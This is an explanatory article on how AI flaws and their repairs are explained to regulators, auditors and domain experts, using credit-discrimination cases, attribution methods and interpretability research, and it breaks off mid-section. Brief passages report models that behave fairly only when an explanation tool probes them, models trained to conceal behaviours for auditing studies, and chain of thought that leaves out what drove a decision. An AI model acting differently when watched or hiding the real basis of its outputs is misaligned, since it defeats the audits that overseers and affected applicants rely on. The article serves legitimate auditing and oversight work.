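# Explaining AI Vulnerabilities and Repairs to Regulators, Auditors and Domain Experts

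## What has to be explained, to whom, and for what decision

Explaining AI vulnerabilities and repairs means telling people who oversee an AI system, but did not build it, how the system fails and what would fix it. These people are bank supervisors, auditors, inspectors, physicians and credit officers, and few are machine-learning specialists. The subject draws on explainable AI (XAI), the branch of machine-learning research that develops methods for showing why a model produced an output, and on the older practice of supervising the models that regulated firms use. The two fit together poorly. *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021), a case study from inside a US consumer lender, argues that XAI researchers mostly write for other experts, while many of the people who must act on an explanation in a business are compliance officers and lawyers.

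### A refused loan in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, although he had no payment defaults on record and it had not looked at his income. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes two answers he got when he asked why. Neither told him which facts about him had counted. The company first replied that its decision required no justification. It then said that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, and that such ratings can differ a good deal from the applicant's own profile.

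He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. The scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people who shared the applicant's place of residence, gender, age or mother tongue. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. A year later the Finnish data protection authority ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to report the changes by 30 April 2019, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), which the European Data Protection Board republished.

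An official may read in such a report that place of residence no longer enters the score. Even if that is true, the refusals could continue because another input correlates with where people live, or because the company misjudged the cause from the start. The official must accept or reject the company's account and its fix, probably without being able to read the model.

### Vulnerability, remediation, explanation, fidelity

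A *vulnerability* is a repeatable way in which an AI system fails or can be made to fail. The term covers bias, reliance on a misleading cue, security weaknesses and unauthorised behaviour. A scoring rule that wrongly refuses a loan applicant is a vulnerability because it will also refuse the next applicant with the same profile, unlike a clerk's typing error that affects only one application.

*Remediation* means the steps that remove a vulnerability or limit its harm, and the test that shows those steps worked. Deleting an input without testing the result is incomplete remediation.

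An *explanation* is any account of why a model behaves as it does, from a table of influential inputs to a written report. Svea Ekonomi's two replies were explanations by this definition, but poor ones. *On Two XAI Cultures* sets a practical minimum, which is that an explanation should enable its reader to make a decision, take an action or better understand how the system reached its output. Official bodies define the related terms differently. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings led there. They note that NIST, the US standards body, uses the two words the other way round. A supervisor who asks for an "explainable" model therefore needs to say which question the firm should answer.

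*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model really does. Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, supplies an unglamorous example of low fidelity. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document in the case, employees who declined an applicant by hand had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of that menu left out some of the educational variables that the company's models used. If the true reason was missing, the employee chose another, and the applicant received a plausible notice with the wrong reason on it. (Earnest denies the allegations. It agreed to pay $2.5 million, in a settlement that ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates to July 10, 2025.)

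Low fidelity can also be deliberate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that detect when a standard explanation tool is probing them and behave fairly only then. A clean result from the tool therefore doesn't show how such a model treats applicants.

### Three readers and their powers

What an explanation has to contain depends on who reads it and what that person can do next.

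| Reader | Usually knows | Usually sees | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The law and the industry; seldom machine learning | What the firm submits, plus whatever the regulator demands | Approve, ask for more, restrict use, order a correction, close the case |
| Auditor | The criteria and how to test against them; technical skill varies widely | Anything from the model's answers to queries up to its internal workings, as the firm or the law allows | Ask for more, report a failure, decline to sign off |
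| Domain expert | The field: medicine, credit, fraud | One case at a time, with the model's output and perhaps a reason | Override a single output, raise an alarm |

A regulator can approve a model with conditions, as well as approve or reject it outright. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing about banks and insurers, suggest that supervisors could let a firm use a complex model with a limited gap in explainability if it performs clearly better than a simple one and the firm adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. For models that compute a bank's required capital, supervisors could restrict the model to certain kinds of exposure or set a floor under its results. Where the potential harm is large, they could require the firm to be ready to stop using the model quickly. Supervisors would need different information for each option. Pérez-Cruz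 and colleagues also warn that supervisors may not fully understand even a well-documented model, and that training staff to read such submissions "is no trivial task".

Auditors differ in technical skill and in how much access they have to the model. At the lender in *On Two XAI Cultures*, the people checking the model against fair-lending rules were in-house compliance and legal staff. Most had law degrees, and none had a technical degree. They could explain what a standard deviation measures, sketch a bell curve, and read a ranked list of influential inputs or a single decision tree. They would have needed long training to read the plots that data scientists commonly draw from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Elsewhere, an auditor may be a specialist with full access to the model, or with hardly any because the firm bought it from a vendor that won't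 give access to its internals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models.

Domain experts have the narrowest power and use it most often. The Massachusetts document alleges that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, with no written policy for exceptions and no routine for recording them. It also alleges that later, when an automated system failed to generate a reason for a refusal, an employee had to work out the reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application". An override can correct the decision for one applicant, but it doesn't change the model, and if nobody records it, the regulator and the auditor lose the signal that something is wrong.

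### From noticing to verified repair

A useful explanation helps any of these readers notice the flaw and understand its cause and extent, and then choose a proportionate remedy and tell whether it worked.

One well-chosen number is often enough to reveal a problem. The lender in *On Two XAI Cultures* gave its compliance staff an impact ratio for each protected group. This ratio is the group's approval rate divided by that of a baseline group. In the published example, the baseline rate was about 7.2% and one group's rate was about 6.2%, giving a ratio of 0.87. Another group's ratio was 1.16. A lawyer can understand these ratios without help. According to the Attorney General, Earnest never ran a test of this kind on its models. In the Finnish case, a refused customer noticed the problem.

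The ratio does not show the cause. To find it, the lender's machine-learning team went back to technical methods, such as fitting a simple decision tree to imitate the model and looking for odd splits. A counterfactual states what change to the applicant would have changed the result. In the Finnish case, the counterfactual that a woman would have got the loan was enough to identify the cause for one man, but it did not show how many others the system had refused in the same way. A problem can also extend beyond the model under review. The Massachusetts allegations centre on the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a given college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had dropped that variable from its refinancing model in 2017, but it had designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate decisions from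 the refinancing business. A reader who checked only the current inputs could therefore have missed an inherited problem.

The next decision is what remedy would be proportionate, which requires knowing which part of the system causes the harm. The Finnish tribunal distinguished between scoring factors. According to FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, it held that a lender may never use gender, found the use of native language particularly reprehensible, and accepted that age might have a place, mainly for young applicants. The Massachusetts settlement also distinguishes between parts of the lending process. It bars the Cohort Default Rate and a school-rank variable from every current and future model, and requires training, documentation and yearly checks for human underwriting.

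The two authorities differ most on verification. The Finnish data protection order required the company to report how it had changed its processing. Such a report describes what the company did, but doesn't establish whether the wrongful refusals stopped. Earnest must review its own compliance within 180 days, correct any problems within another 90, report within 60 days of finishing, and then report annually for three years. It must also test its underwriting models for fair lending every year and after events such as a model update, and hand over raw data on request. The document states that it "does not constitute an approval" of the company's practices. Earnest's terms seem sounder, since the authority can repeat the test itself instead of relying on the company's summary.

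### How a reader can pass one link and fail the next

Understanding a model better does not necessarily help a reader catch its mistakes. The best direct evidence for this comes from a study of consumers. In *Credit where credit is due*, a 2025 research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues showed 8,860 British adults five credit decisions, three of them wrong, and paid them for correct judgements. A comparison group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which inputs the algorithm had used and how much each one mattered, and one of these groups also saw the exact decision rule.

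People in the more detailed groups learned more about the model. The share who could name its most important input rose from 67% to about 84%. They were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision, and 12 to 16 points more likely to call the information sufficient. But their judgement got worse, with overall accuracy falling from 82% by 3 to 7 points. In one scenario, the algorithm refused an applicant because of a single input and ignored an income of £180,000. In the comparison group, 77% challenged that refusal, against about 59% of those shown the decision rule. The authors suggest this may be because people given a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense.

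The participants were members of the public, and a trained examiner might do better. Still, *feeling informed* moved in the opposite direction from performance in this trial, which is enough reason to leave it out of the chain.

Investigators can also have good evidence and fail to understand it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to conceal one of 14 troubling behaviours, and gave an AI agent various tools to find them. Some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not help the agent, because it underused them, could not distinguish relevant evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from what it saw. The study tested an AI agent, so the size of this problem for human auditors is unknown.

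Knowing what causes a model's behavior is also not enough to repair it. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports experiments that alter the internal features of models that flag employees as security risks. The conclusions these experiments appeared to support depended on the researchers' choice of comparison cases and controls, and the paper lists a benign "repair" among the things its results do not establish. An auditor who learns that a feature drives the alerts does not yet know what else will change if the firm switches it off.

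*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to state all this exactly. It describes a reader's task by four elements: an unknown state of the world, the actions open to the reader, a utility for each combination of action and state, and a signal. For a developer repairing a model, the state is the true labels of new data, the action is the choice of a corrected model, the utility is that model's accuracy, and the signal consists of the inputs X, the predictions Ŷ and the explanation Z. For the Finnish official the state would be whether the company's fix has ended the wrongful refusals, and the actions would be to accept, ask for more or order a further correction. Decision theory then has a standard measure of what the explanation adds:

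value of Z = E[ maxₐ E(u | X, Ŷ, Z) ] − E[ maxₐ E(u | X, Ŷ) ]

In words, it is the reader's expected utility from the best action chosen with the explanation, minus the same quantity without it. For an ideal reader this is never negative, because such a reader can ignore Z. Real readers can do worse with an explanation. Two of the groups in the British trial saw identical material except that one also saw the decision rule, and that group did 2 to 12 points worse on the wrong decisions.

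### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory of this sort can prove that no reader could settle a question from a given kind of explanation, and it can show what an ideal reader would gain, but it can't predict what a compliance officer will do in practice.

Researchers need experiments with random assignment to attribute a difference in judgement to the explanation itself, and even then only for the people and the task they studied. Few such experiments exist. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had run any kind of human study.

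When researchers plant flaws in a model on purpose, they know what an audit should find and can count both misses and false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a test of a language model that could only put queries to clinical prediction models. It found the planted flaw in 96% of blinded runs and nearly always listed it first. However, it also listed about ten problems per run on flawed models and more on clean ones, and most of these failed a check that the researchers had fixed in advance. Such a list for a sound model could alarm a regulator without good reason. The planted flaws were also large, artificial and of three kinds announced beforehand, so the 96% rate is weak evidence that the method would find small or unexpected faults.

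Repair studies go further by asking people to change a model, or propose a change, and then measuring what the change did. Interviews and official guidance record what readers say they need. The compliance and legal staff at the US lender wanted documentation, precise figures, back-tests, and explanations as rigorous as they could understand. A firm has good reason to take these preferences seriously, but they don't show whether an explanation improves people's judgment. In the British trial, more than nine in ten people in every group called the information helpful, even in the group that made the worst judgments.

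Case reports involve a real authority, real applicants and money at stake, which the other kinds of evidence mostly lack. But they have no comparison group, and a settlement records allegations that the company may deny, as Earnest does. The Finnish file doesn't show whether a more candid first reply to the applicant would have spared the Ombudsman a year's investigation.

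## How explanation methods turn a flaw into something a reader can check

A small credit model is enough to compare the methods. It uses two facts about an applicant. I is 1 if the applicant's income is high, and P is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged. Each is 0 otherwise.

Score = 40 + 30·I − 10·P − 20·I·P

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more, so there are only four kinds of applicant.

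| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Not flagged | 70 | Approved |
| High | Flagged | 40 | Refused |
| Low | Not flagged | 40 | Refused |
| Low | Flagged | 30 | Refused |

High earners in the flagged area lose 30 points for where they live and end up with the same score as low earners from elsewhere. A reader who has this table needs no explanation method. Real models have far too many inputs for such a table, and each explanation method recovers only part of what the table would show. The case of one refused applicant, with I = P = 1, illustrates what each method gives the reviewer.

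### Feature attribution

SHAP is among the methods that British financial firms use most, according to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. It gives each input its Shapley value, a quantity from the theory of cooperative games. The calculation starts from a baseline applicant, here I = P = 0 with a score of 40. It then switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how far each switch moves the score. The order of switching affects the result, so the method averages over all orders:

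φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of n inputs, and S is any group of those inputs that excludes input i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others keep the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

The two inputs can be switched in two orders. Switching income first raises the score from 40 to 70, and switching postcode then returns it to 40, so income gets +30 and postcode gets −30. Switching postcode first lowers the score from 40 to 30, and switching income then returns it to 40, so postcode gets −10 and income gets +10. The averages are +20 for income and −20 for postcode. They sum to zero, which is the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline's.

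A non-specialist sees two bars of equal length pointing in opposite directions. From these, a compliance officer can see that the postcode counts against the applicant and ask why. But the bars don't show that the penalty depends on income. A reader who adds back 20 points to undo the penalty gets 60, although the same applicant would score 70 outside the flagged area. A different model, 40 + 20·I − 20·P, would give this applicant the same score and the same two bars. That model subtracts 20 points from everyone in the flagged area, while the lender's subtracts 30 from high earners and 10 from low earners.

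The attributions also depend on the baseline. Income gets 0 and postcode gets −30 when the baseline is an approved high earner from elsewhere (I = 1, P = 0). Both sets of numbers are correct, but they use different baselines, so a reader can't check an attribution table that omits its baseline.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces bars that look much like SHAP's but mean something different. It runs the model on slightly altered copies of the applicant, gives the closest copies the most weight, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Its coefficients describe how the model behaves near that applicant, whereas SHAP's values divide up the distance from a baseline. The analyst chooses how quickly the weight falls as the copies become less similar to the applicant. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, LIME returns +20 and −20, as SHAP does. If the weight on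 the applicant who differs in both respects shrinks to zero, it returns +10 and −30. Each effect has the same direction under both settings but a different size.

### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A program finds a counterfactual by trying changes to the applicant's details, smallest first, until the decision flips. Lowering this applicant's income gives a score of 30, and the loan is still refused. Changing the postcode to one outside the flagged area gives a score of 70, and the loan is approved. The reader learns that the same applicant would get the loan if they lived outside the flagged area, and anyone who can submit a test application can check this.

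That sentence is excellent evidence for a supervisor, but the applicant would have to move house to act on it, which makes it poor advice. As in the Finnish case, it also covers only one person. A low earner in the flagged area loses 10 points for the postcode but would still be refused after moving, so no counterfactual that changes only the postcode will reveal the penalty. If the lender later lowered its threshold to 40, those 10 points would start to affect decisions.

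Time is another constraint. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a 14-item checklist for explanations in medicine, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) consider counterfactuals impractical where clinicians must decide quickly, as in intensive care. They consider attributions and saliency maps more suitable there because people can read them quickly.

A saliency map is the image equivalent of an attribution. It estimates how strongly the model's output would respond to a slight change in each pixel and colours the picture accordingly. Suppose the credit model worked from a scanned form. At this applicant's values, the score changes by 30 points per unit of P and by 10 per unit of I, so the postcode box would be three times as bright as the income box, and an inspector would know at once where to look. Many saliency maps drop the sign, so the brightness does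 not show whether the postcode helped or hurt the applicant. It also does not show what in the box matters, which could be the code itself, the handwriting or a clerk's stamp.

The method is most convincing when the map highlights something plainly irrelevant to the task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a philosophical critique of a newer method, recalls an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Anyone would understand a map that highlighted the tag. When experts can mark the relevant region in advance, Brankovic and colleagues suggest reporting a hit rate, which measures how well the highlighted areas match that region.

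### Decision rules and subgroup searches

A decision tree fitted to the model's decisions, like the one the US lender's team searched for odd splits, can also supply a rule for non-specialists. Here the rule is *approve if income is high and the postcode is not flagged; otherwise refuse*. It matches the model in all four cases and shows the interaction between income and postcode that the SHAP bars did not show. It leaves out the scores, so it does not show the 10-point penalty on low earners. Bigger models also need bigger trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so an analyst writing for non-specialists has to prune the tree.

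A subgroup search divides past cases by combinations of attributes, compares approval or error rates across the groups, and ranks the gaps that are too large to be chance. In the example, it would find that the model approves every high earner outside the flagged area and none inside it. A search on postcode alone would make the problem look smaller. If a fifth of applicants outside the area have high incomes, it would show approval rates of 20% outside the area and 0% inside it. Of these methods, subgroup search best measures the extent of a problem, but it does not establish the cause, because people in different areas differ in many ways besides their postcode.

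Paired inputs get closer to the cause because the two inputs in each pair differ in only one fact. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison for language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. One language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes facts that might matter. The system then writes two versions of each test application, one with the fact strengthened and one with it removed. When the two versions get different decisions, a statistical test checks whether one version is favored more often than chance would explain. The test's threshold gets stricter as the number of proposed facts grows.

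In a test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.7 percentage points. The effect is small, and some of the synthetic applicants were implausible, but a credit officer can compare the two versions of an application and see that the finances are identical.

### Instability, correlated inputs and low fidelity

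The LIME result that moved from −20 to −30 is a mild case of instability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can lead to drastically different explanations, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Brankovic and colleagues suggest that developers recompute the explanation on repeated samples of, say, 70% of the data, or retrain the model from different random starting points, and report how much the rankings change. Retraining takes longer but is more reliable, because resampling mostly captures variation in the data. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend checking whether different methods pick out the same inputs across a group of patients, and whether they agree on the direction of each effect for a single patient. Auditors in any field could reasonably ask for tests of both stability and agreement between methods.

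Correlated inputs cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the lender also records Q, which is 1 if the applicant banks at a branch serving the flagged area, and suppose Q nearly always equals P. Training might then spread the penalty over both:

Score = 40 + 30·I − 5·P − 5·Q − 10·I·P − 10·I·Q

Everyone whose P and Q agree gets the same score as before, but the Shapley value of postcode for our applicant has halved to −10, and the branch has the other −10. An auditor who investigates any input that moves the score by more than 15 points would have flagged the original model but would pass this one, so related inputs need to be read as a group. Brankovic and colleagues describe a clinical case in which one method may highlight respiratory rate and another oxygen flow, though both reflect the same breathing problem. They add that SHAP and LIME do not establish causal relationships. The −20 therefore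 describes the credit model and is not evidence that living in the area makes anyone default.

Low fidelity does the most damage when the explanation disagrees with the model about the people the flaw harms. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants are high earners from the flagged area. If an analyst prunes the tree to *approve if income is high*, the resulting rule agrees with the model in 90 cases out of 100, but all ten disagreements are applicants whom the flaw harms. Fidelity is 90% overall but 0% within that group, so a reader should ask for both figures.

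### White-box methods

A language model that judged loan applications from their text would turn that text into *activations*, long lists of numbers at each stage of processing. These lists would have no postcode column to inspect, so researchers use white-box methods to try to describe the numbers in terms people understand.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

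x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + zₘ·dₘ, with most of the z equal to zero

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and z is its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the z values. A person must then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In the loan case, a reader might see a feature labelled "poor district" activate on the applicant's address. Researchers test a feature's effect by *steering* the model, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes.

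*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole process of turning a flaw into something a reader can check. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately bad advice, for example about car maintenance, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after that training and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had grown. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled the behaviour most strongly. They named one of these the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained model. An outsider can follow the resulting short list and graph.

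A clear feature label is weak evidence that the model works with that concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance, and the best design recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with key parts frozen at or near random values did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The steering results of Wang and colleagues are stronger evidence because steering shifted behaviour both ways. They show that a direction affects behaviour, but not whether its label correctly describes why.

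Natural-language autoencoders replace the dictionary with English descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at Anthropic, in which one model turns an activation into a short description and another turns the description back into an activation. The two train together to make the reconstruction match the original, and they recover 60–80% of the variance. Non-specialists can read the output without training, which makes its errors more dangerous. The descriptions contain invented details at a substantial rate, and longer training did not reduce it. The developers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirm their conclusions by other means.

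Šekrst and Geld argue that the errors follow from the training goal. The same argument applies to a loan description such as "an address in the flagged area; the model is protecting the lender from default". The second model may need only the opening words to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about protecting the lender can be false with little or no effect on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy and covered only claims about the text, not the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat a description as testimony, or treat the lack of one as evidence that the model did nothing wrong. Nobody has tested this on regulators, but the worry seems well founded given how the output reads.

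The newest work, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), made descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. Applying the same pressure throughout training made the descriptions vague. The paper also tested whether a description could show that a misleading hint, rather than ordinary confusion, had caused a wrong answer. The improvements did not help with this, which is what matters in the loan case, where the official wants to know whether the postcode caused the refusal.

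Editing the input is a more direct way to check what causes a flaw. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a Google model, Gemma, that misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They then gave an AI agent three tools that read activations, including two kinds of autoencoder, and asked it to predict the effect of such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than from the transcript alone. The natural-language descriptions almost always touched on both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

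An auditor who can rerun the model should start by editing, since a complete investigation this way costs about one or two dollars. White-box tools are more useful for suggesting what to edit, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent did best with tools that generate varied prompts.

### The model's own stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* is the easiest explanation for a non-specialist to read. The loan model might write that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. But the text may leave out what decided the case. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut around it. If the postcode affects the answer through the shortcut, the reasoning can be fluent and sensible without mentioning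 it.

Arcuschin and colleagues found this in the religion example. When the added sentence flipped a loan decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, and the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the loan. A credit officer who read only one of the two files would have had no reason to object.

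Models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges what influenced an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, the share in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword count found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the private thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an official who receives only the final answer should ask for the thinking text too. The exact percentages call for some caution. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and quiz questions with planted hints are quite different from credit files.

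A model's reasoning alone also can't show an auditor whether its output is biased. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in the thinking steps was correlated with bias in the output, but at less than 0.6 in most cases.

### Deleting the postcode

Suppose that the lender accepts the finding, deletes the postcode and retrains the model. If the training data still contain the old pattern of decisions, the new model can learn it through another input. Here it gives the branch, Q, the role that postcode used to have:

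Score = 40 + 30·I − 10·Q − 20·I·Q

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites work by Raghavan and colleagues on hiring tools, which found that adverse impact can arise even when protected attributes are not among the inputs.

Most of the explanations now make the model look better than it is. The SHAP chart has no bar for postcode and shows −20 for "branch". According to the counterfactual, the applicant would have got the loan at another branch, which sounds like an administrative quirk.

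Outcomes show what has happened. Take 100 pairs of high earners who match on everything relevant to credit, one from the flagged area and one from outside. A pair fails if the two get different decisions. Under the original model, all 100 pairs fail. Now let the branch match the postcode in 90 of the 100 pairs, so that 90 of the applicants from the flagged area have Q = 1, while the other ten and all the partners have Q = 0. In 90 pairs the scores are still 40 and 70. In the remaining ten, both people score 70. The repair has fixed ten pairs, and 90 of 100 still fail. (If the branch were wrong equally often among the partners, and independently, the expected number would be 82.)

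The result depends on how the lender builds the pairs. If it instead changed only the postcode on each application, every pair would pass, because the new model has no postcode input, and the lender could truthfully report 100 passes out of 100. That tests whether the model uses the postcode directly. Comparing matched applicants, with the branches and other details that people in each area really have, tests whether people are still refused loans because of where they live. The official needs both results, but the second is the one that bears on harm. Matching is never perfect, so a few pairs may fail for legitimate reasons, which need checking by hand.

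### The contents of a remediation statement

Each mistake in the example points to something that the lender's account of the repair has to include.

| Element | In the postcode case | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Area lowers the score, most of all for high earners, through postcode or anything that stands in for it | The lender deletes a column and keeps the effect |
| Extent | The number of high earners refused in the flagged area since launch, plus the 10-point penalty on low earners | One complainant gets a loan and the others stay refused |
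| Change made | Postcode removed, model retrained; which data, which version, what date | Nobody can tell which model the test results describe |
| Before-and-after test | The same 100 matched pairs: 100 failures before, 90 after; how the lender built them | A field edit passes as proof of repair |
| Remaining risk | Branch still carries the penalty; other stand-ins not yet tested | The reader takes a partial repair for a complete one |
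| Condition for withdrawal | A failure rate that stops the model, who stops it, and what replaces it | The model keeps running while people argue |

An honest statement would report that the repair failed. The lender might then remove the branch as well, retrain, and find no failures in 100 pairs. But if the true failure rate were 3%, a test of 100 pairs would still find no failures about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The lender could base the withdrawal condition on that 3% rate, for instance by testing 100 new pairs each month and returning to manual decisions if more than three fail. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does, and the regulator may well want a stricter one than the lender.

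### Choosing a remedy

| Type of flaw | Remedy | Explanation that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or mismatched training records | Data correction | A lead from the behaviour to particular records, confirmed by reading them |
| Unwanted pattern or proxy learned in training | Retraining | Attribution or feature evidence of the pattern, with paired tests before and after |
| Failure confined to a group or situation | Restricted use | Subgroup search |
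| Small, rare or uncertain effect | Monitoring | Subgroup rates over time, with their margin of error |
| Fault that arrived with an update | Rollback | The same paired tests on the old and new versions |

Correcting training data requires the most specific evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural-language descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a foreign speaker. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. Those records, rather than the descriptions, justified changing the data. A lender should check its own records in the same way, because if past staff refused people from the flagged area without good cause,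 any model trained on those refusals will learn the penalty.

Retraining can take little data when the unwanted pattern is narrow. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had begun to behave maliciously after training on insecure computer code, and 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the behaviour on their measure. But as the credit example shows, retraining can also move a fault somewhere else, so the test has to cover the harm as well as the old mechanism.

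Restricting a model's use to avoid a flaw depends on knowing which cases the flaw affects. A subgroup search can justify sending every high earner from the flagged area to a human underwriter, but one applicant's SHAP chart can't, because it covers only that applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list broader restrictions from guidance by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. An insurer can use a complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one, or ensure that the complex model fails safely or passes the case to a person when conditions are unfamiliar.

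Monitoring suits flaws that are too small or uncertain to justify stopping the system. Internal features may help, since the "toxic persona" feature sometimes indicated a problem before it appeared in the model's sampled answers. Relying on such a signal without behavioural tests would be unwise, because even partly random autoencoders score well. Monitoring alone is the wrong remedy for the postcode flaw, because the lender would keep refusing creditworthy people while it collected data.

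Rollback is the fastest remedy, but it works only if the older version passes the test that the new one fails. The lender's original model fails all 100 pairs, so going back to it would make things worse. Some firms may have no earlier version to return to. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change when a model updates automatically as new data arrive. A firm that runs such a model would have to save dated copies before anything goes wrong.

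## Theory: what an auditor can learn from explanations

The credit model in the last section fits on one line, so anyone can check an explanation against it. An auditor outside a firm usually can't see the model's formula, so they submit cases, read the answers and try to infer whether the model has a particular fault. Theorists measure how hard this is by counting the cases the auditor needs, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it reduces that number.

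*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) treats an audit as a series of exchanges between an auditor and a firm whose model is confidential. The auditor sends a case, and the firm returns the model's decision and an explanation of a kind both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor then sends another case or gives a verdict on whether the model is sensitive to one input, such as postcode. Two cases form a pair if they match in everything except that input, and a pair is *responsive* if its two cases get different decisions. The model's sensitivity, s, is the share of all pairs that are responsive. A successful auditor always answers "no" when s = 0, and answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ when s > ε. So ε is the threshold above which the auditor aims to catch sensitivity, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it.

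An auditor can find a responsive pair without explanations by testing random pairs. If a share ε of pairs is responsive, the chance that none of n random pairs is responsive is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To reduce that chance to δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs, or about 300 for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. This method works on any model, so an explanation is worth requesting only if it lets the auditor find a responsive pair with fewer tests.

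### Why one counterfactual can be enough

The best case for explanations is a linear classifier, which approves or refuses according to the sign of a weighted sum:

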